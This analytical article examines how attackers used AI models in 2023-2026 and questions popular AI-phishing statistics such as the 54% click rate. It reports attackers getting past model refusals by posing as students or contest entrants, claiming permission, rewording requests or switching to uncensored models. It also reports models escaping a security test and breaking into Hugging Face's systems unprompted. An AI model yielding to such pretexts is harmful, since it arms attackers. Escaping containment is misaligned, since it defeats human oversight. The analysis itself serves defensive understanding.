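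Unit 42's argument about behaviour is stronger than its count. Many security products now watch what a program does, and ransomware has to encrypt files no matter who or what wrote it. An article by the email-security company xorlab on a talk at the Black Hat Europe conference says that rewriting malware with an LLM sometimes gets it past one security tool. The success rate is low and drops quickly against several tools at once, and the technique rarely defeats products that monitor behaviour. The new element is the automation of tricks that attackers already knew.

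Google's May 2026 report describes two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that suspected Russian attackers used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain large amounts of harmless AI-written code as camouflage. For example, LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight-saving setting in 32 places, and comments in CANFAIL identify some of its code as unused. Google gave no figures for how well the camouflage worked.

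The Huntress case probably shows the practical problem better. The script was unique, so no antivirus company could have had a signature for it. But the attacker had logged in with stolen credentials and used the script to list the network's users and computers, which is suspicious behaviour in itself. AI can now produce working code that signatures miss, which weakens Lerner's objection considerably, but it has not yet given attackers a reliable way past defences that look at behaviour.

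### What people still did themselves

By late 2025 state-backed groups were using LLMs at every stage of their operations. Google's November report covers Chinese, Iranian and North Korean groups that used Gemini to research targets, write and repair code, and navigate unfamiliar systems. When the model refused, some claimed to be students or contestants in a hacking competition. The Iranian group MuddyWater, which was moving from public tools to its own malware, gave Gemini a script that contained an encryption key and the address of its control server, and Google used both to disrupt the group's campaign.

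Google repeatedly described these uses as productivity gains rather than new capabilities. In February 2026, it still saw no "paradigm shift" among state-backed groups, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to break into 17 organisations, steal data and demand ransoms, according to xorlab. Claude helped to plan the attacks, choose what to steal and set the ransoms. That autumn, Anthropic disclosed a Chinese espionage campaign against around 30 technology firms, banks and government agencies, in which Claude Code did 80–90% of the work. The hackers succeeded in only a "small number of cases", according to a CSO article on longform.social. A percentage of tasks is an awkward measure of human involvement, because choosing a target may take one decision while scanning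 it may take thousands of steps.

In March 2026 Microsoft wrote that people still chose the aims and targets and decided when to deploy malware. Its most advanced example was Coral Sleet, a North Korean group that used AI tools to write and rewrite malware, build fake company websites, set up servers and test its programs. Microsoft had seen other early experiments with AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, but no large-scale use. It thought the agents' unreliability and the risk to attackers' operations were limiting their use.

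Within a few months, other companies described something closer to the "attack automation" in Dark Reading's headline. Google reported in May that a suspected Chinese group had used agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents searched for weaknesses and switched between tools with little human supervision. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google described AI use on an "industrial scale", but the same report says that attackers, like other users, mostly use LLMs for research and troubleshooting.

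Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reported that several criminal groups had relied on Claude Code throughout campaigns lasting weeks. In July, Defense One (2026) quoted the company as saying that criminals had breached government agencies with AI as the "primary operator". In most of the cases, the attackers' own mistakes or the AI company's monitoring, rather than the victims' security tools, revealed what the AI had done. This suggests that many victims would not know whether AI was involved, though their tools may still have detected the intrusions. Also in July, Axios reported on JadePuffer, an attack in which one hacker had AI agents write exploit code, steal data and negotiate the ransom.

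These accounts conflict less with Microsoft's than they seem to, because Microsoft described typical misuse in early 2026, while Check Point and Axios chose striking cases, several of which occurred later. None of the three says what share of all attacks AI agents carry out.

Anthropic found that such cases also make it harder to judge how dangerous an attacker is. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared a year of the company's misuse cases with a standard catalogue of attack techniques. They questioned the usual assumption that attackers are more dangerous if they are more technically sophisticated or use more techniques.

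The Talos logs give the closest view of how attackers split work between themselves and AI models. Axios reported that hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online and that some of the hackers appeared to be using stolen business accounts. Biasini and his colleagues found three main uses: writing malicious software, expanding criminal operations and looking for software flaws. Novices produced malware that worked but did little, and they struggled to improve it. Skilled users got what the researchers called "astonishing capabilities" from the same kinds of tools. Hughes and colleagues likewise found on criminal forums that AI was most helpful to people who could already program.

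The models' safeguards made little difference. Most users said they had permission, and the model went ahead. One switched to an uncensored model when the first refused. Another was running attacks that flood websites with traffic, and the model had already built his tools by the time it objected. Hackers who leave their logs exposed may be more careless than most, so the sample could understate what the best attackers do with AI.

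Biasini and his colleagues expect the human part to shrink. They cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems without anyone directing them to. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the safeguards for the test. The researchers think criminals could do the same with models of this ability, and that some will eventually try.

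## AI-written phishing and the figures behind it, 2023 to 2026

Lemos's 2023 and 2024 articles presented AI as an aid to familiar scams and phishing. By spring 2026, Dark Reading was making a much bigger claim in the headline "AI Phishing Is No. 1 With a Bullet for Cyberattackers". That article is not known to be by Lemos.

According to daily.dev, the article reported that AI-powered phishing had become the top method of initial access in the first quarter of 2026. Fixed Intel, another news-summary site, describes its theme as a move from small campaigns to "1-to-1 personalized attacks". The argument relies heavily on two statistics. Cisco's Talos group traced over 35% of the compromises it investigated to phishing, and Microsoft data showed a 54% click-through rate for AI-assisted phishing, compared with a baseline of 12%. Neither statistic measures how often attackers used AI to break in.

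### What Talos counted

Cisco Talos (2026) reports quarterly on the break-ins its incident-response team has handled. For the first quarter of 2026, it attributed "over a third" of the cases with a known entry point to phishing. That figure covers all phishing, whether a person or a model wrote the message. The only 35% in the Talos text refers to weaknesses in multi-factor authentication. daily.dev's summary gives 35% for both phishing and these weaknesses, so either the two figures are the same by coincidence or somebody mixed them up.

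The number of cases was also small. A list of techniques at the end of the Talos report gives an estimated five cases of phishing and four in which attackers logged in with valid accounts, so one fewer phishing case would have made the two equal. Malicious websites and flaws in internet-facing software account for three each.

Phishing came first largely because attacks on internet-facing applications declined. Those attacks had reached 62% of Talos's cases in the second half of 2025, when attackers widely exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software. By early 2026 their share had dropped to 18%, which Talos attributed mainly to patches and better detection. Phishing had also been the leading method in the first half of 2025.

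Talos documented AI in one phishing case, in which attackers targeting a public body used Softr, an AI service for building web applications, to make a fake login page for Microsoft email accounts. This was the first time Talos had identified a specific AI tool in a phishing campaign it investigated, though it had moderate confidence that criminals had used Softr since May 2023. The case shows how someone who can't program could produce a phishing page quickly, but it doesn't establish whether a person or AI wrote the email. Other attackers may have used AI without leaving evidence, so this one case is a minimum, not an estimate of AI's share of phishing.

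Dark Reading may not have been the first to add "AI" to the finding. ITWeb, a South African technology site, cited a statement from Talos when it reported that "AI-powered phishing" was the quarter's biggest threat. Cisco may therefore have gone further in its publicity than its researchers did in their report.

Phishing remained prominent in the second quarter, when Cisco Talos, on its podcast, described a "sharp surge" in phishing and abuse of login systems. Talos reported that attackers had got around multi-factor authentication by intercepting logins, stealing the tokens that keep users signed in, and wearing people down with repeated approval requests, none of which requires an LLM.

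Phishing's rank also depends on how a company classifies attacks. In its Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2025) attributed 8% of its incident-response cases to phishing in the year to June 2024 and 6% in the following year. It counted other social engineering separately, at 8% and then 10%. Another Microsoft team, which analyses security alerts, put phishing at 35%. That team's largest category, at 47%, was ClickFix, in which a fake pop-up or support message tricks people into pasting a harmful command into their computers. Many people would also call some of those attacks phishing.

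### Where the 54% came from

Microsoft compared "AI-automated phishing emails" with "standard attempts" and reported a 4.5-fold increase. In the same paragraph, it cites an academic preprint whose summary contains both percentages and an estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, which Microsoft repeats. The figures therefore come from an experiment, not from attacks on Microsoft's customers. PC Gamer's headline, *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often*, went further than Microsoft by adding "than human ones".

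For that experiment, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and emails around universities, offering each a $5 gift card or donation (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, 2024). Participants gave their university and field of work. They expected targeted marketing emails and didn't know the researchers would track their clicks.

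The researchers divided them at random into four groups. For two of the groups, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person, compiled a profile and wrote an individual email. The researchers could correct the emails for one of these groups before sending them. The other two groups received emails that people had written or adapted. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), gives percentages that correspond to these numbers of clicks:

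| Email | Tailoring | People who clicked | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic scam | Slight: one email that mentioned a seminar | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Human expert | Moderate: one email designed for students and researchers | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| AI | High: a separate email for each person | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| AI with human help | High: a separate email, corrected where necessary | 14 of 25 | 56% |

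PC Gamer's reading can't be right, because the emails written by human experts did as well as those written by AI. The generic message was spam from the researchers' own inboxes, toned down until email programs stopped blocking it. The experts' message, supposedly from an academic offering research positions with a deadline, was tailored to its readers and used established methods of persuasion. The difference between 12% and 54% therefore measures the effect of tailoring and persuasive writing, which both the experts and the AI supplied.

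The experiment didn't include a generic AI-written email, which would have helped separate the effect of who wrote the email from the effect of personalising it. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) treats it as established that personalised phishing generally works better than untargeted campaigns. Its user study compares AI-written spear phishing with real spear-phishing emails, which is a fairer test of AI, but it measures how suspicious people find the messages rather than whether they click.

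The groups in the Heiding experiment were small enough for chance to strongly affect the results. The usual 95% margin of error for a click-through rate *p* in a group of *n* people is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 14 clicks among 26 people, the rate is 54% plus or minus 19 percentage points, or about 35% to 73%. The margin on the difference between AI and the human experts is 28 points, so the result is compatible with AI being much better or much worse than the experts. The AI emails' advantage over the generic scam is more certain, at 42 points with a margin of 23.

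A mistake may also have raised the experts' score. The link accidentally appeared in expanded form in 11 of their 24 emails, and 72% of those recipients (eight people) clicked, compared with 38% (five people) of the other 13. The groups are too small to tell whether the mistake caused the extra clicks, but without it the experts might not have matched the AI.

Rates in workplaces could be quite different. The participants had signed up to receive emails, and many were students, for whom an offer of research work is attractive. But only 60 of the 101 either clicked or claimed their gift card within a week, so some may never have seen the message. Clicking led only to a survey. After a click, a real attacker would usually still have to obtain a password or get the victim to run a program.

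Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, reported in 2025 that AI had beaten expert human writers. This is a stronger claim than Heiding and colleagues made, and it concerns the comparison PC Gamer thought it was reporting. The two results don't conflict, since a margin of 28 points is wide enough that AI could have been better in the Heiding experiment too. The AI emails in that experiment also came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model far behind those of 2026.

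### The same result for less work

Even if AI only matches a skilled person at phishing, it can change which attacks are worth the effort. Two of the researchers did the AI tool's job by hand for four targets. They needed about 23 minutes to research each person and another 10 to write the email. Checking and correcting the AI's work took less than three minutes per email, and the fully automated version cost about four cents per email.

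Heiding and colleagues estimated how much a criminal could earn from phishing emails. They multiplied the payoff from a successful attack, which they assumed to be $136, by the chance of a click and the chance that a click leads to money, which they put at 2.35% in their middle case. At a click-through rate of 54%, each email would bring in about $1.72 on average. Someone who needs half an hour per email would earn around $3.50 an hour, while someone who sends one AI-written email a minute would earn about $103, before wages and other costs.

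These amounts are much less certain than the time savings. The 2.35% comes from ordinary online marketing, because the researchers found no credible estimate for phishing. Their calculation also counts 30 minutes of expert time for each recipient, although a single email served the whole group. The researchers reasonably argue that one email wouldn't suit a larger, more varied audience. But a criminal could choose a narrow group, such as the staff of one university department, and spread the cost of writing a good email across it.

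Building the tool also costs an estimated $16,120 in labour. A criminal in a country with average global wages would have to target about 2,800 people to recover that cost if 7.9% of clicks brought in money, and nearly 46,000 if only 0.6% did. Those numbers are high for a lone beginner but not for a group that already sends phishing emails in bulk. Such a group could now send personalised emails to people who would not previously have been worth half an hour of research.

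Commercial models' safeguards did little to prevent this. Most models refused an explicit request for a phishing email, but the researchers got around the refusals by rewording the request. A stricter filter would also block legitimate users, since a convincing phishing email differs from a genuine one mainly in the sender's intentions.

The information an attacker gives the model seems to matter more than which chatbot the attacker uses. The AI-written emails that people often recognised in Lin and colleagues' study were generated without personal details. In the Heiding experiment, about 40% of survey respondents in the two AI groups said personalisation had made them trust the message.

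AI also helped detect the emails, but results varied widely by model. When asked whether messages were suspicious, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all the AI-written emails but only 81% of the ordinary ones in a collection of 363 phishing messages. GPT-4o caught 15% of the AI emails from the experiment. Claude raised no false alarms, but the test contained only 18 legitimate emails. A filter that wrongly blocked one genuine email in ten, too many for any office, would still have about a 15% chance of passing that test.

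### Counts of emails and campaigns

Other popular statistics measure the amount of phishing or the share that involves AI. In 2023 SlashNext reported that phishing emails had increased nearly 14-fold (a 1,265% rise) since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. SlashNext counted all malicious emails, whether or not AI was used to write them. AI is an obvious possible cause given the timing, but criminals can also send more emails by renting more computers or buying longer lists of addresses.

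The Register's *Most phishing now uses AI, says KnowBe4* reported in April 2026 that KnowBe4, which sells anti-phishing training, had found some use of AI in nearly 86% of the phishing campaigns it detected in the previous six months. That very broad category includes both criminals who ask a chatbot to correct a scam letter's grammar and those who automate the whole campaign.

KnowBe4 counted any sign of AI and found it in nearly all of a large number of campaigns. Talos identified one AI tool in a quarter's investigations, but it was naming a particular product in a case it had investigated, so the two findings are less contradictory than they look.

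More phishing emails don't necessarily mean more break-ins. An email has to get past the filters and persuade someone, and any password it captures has to work despite other protections. A company that receives 14 times as much phishing is no worse off if its filters stop all the additional messages. Even if the 86% figure is accurate, the same criminals could be running much the same campaigns with a more convenient writing tool. Showing that AI caused more break-ins would require comparing how often attacks succeed with and without it, or tracking break-ins over time while accounting for other changes, such as the SharePoint flaws.

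Phishing campaigns that vary their content now send an average of only 1.8 emails before changing it, according to daily.dev. This figure is less prominent in the Dark Reading article than others, but it better indicates how AI might help attackers. Filters that search for copies of a known message have little to match, much as antivirus signatures fail against newly generated code. But filters can still examine the sender, link and request, so varying the content doesn't guarantee delivery.

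### Automation and mistakes in 2026

More recent evidence concerns automation of the whole attack. According to Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026), the security company Huntress saw 1,380% more device-code phishing in the first four months of 2026 than in the second half of 2025. In this kind of attack, the victim enters a code on a login page that looks legitimate, which gives the attacker access to the account without needing the password. Traditional phishing detection often misses these attacks.

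The nearly 15-fold increase compares four months with six. If Huntress was comparing raw totals, the monthly rate rose about 22-fold. Device-code phishing was already spreading quickly before then. Microsoft found that 93% of the device-code phishing it saw in the year covered by its 2025 report occurred in the second half.

Axios linked the growth to criminals who automate entire attacks, even though they generally lack the money and computing power for the most advanced AI. This matters more than better-written emails because it also reduces attackers' work after a victim clicks. But conventional software can also send messages and collect logins, so the Huntress figure doesn't measure AI's effect. It also counts attacks without showing how many led to serious harm.

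Proofpoint's assessments differed that autumn. In October, The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) presented the company's account of AI-written phishing that avoids familiar warning signs, and its method of detecting an email's intent. In November, Proofpoint researcher Selena Larson emphasised attackers' mistakes and saw little added sophistication, Coker reported.

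Both can be true, even allowing for Proofpoint's interest in selling its detection method. A badly run attack can still use fluent emails that lack the awkward phrasing that used to give scams away. In the Talos prompt logs, novices likewise struggled to improve what AI had built for them. Larson's view is also consistent with the Heiding experiment, in which AI did no better than the human experts but took far less human time.
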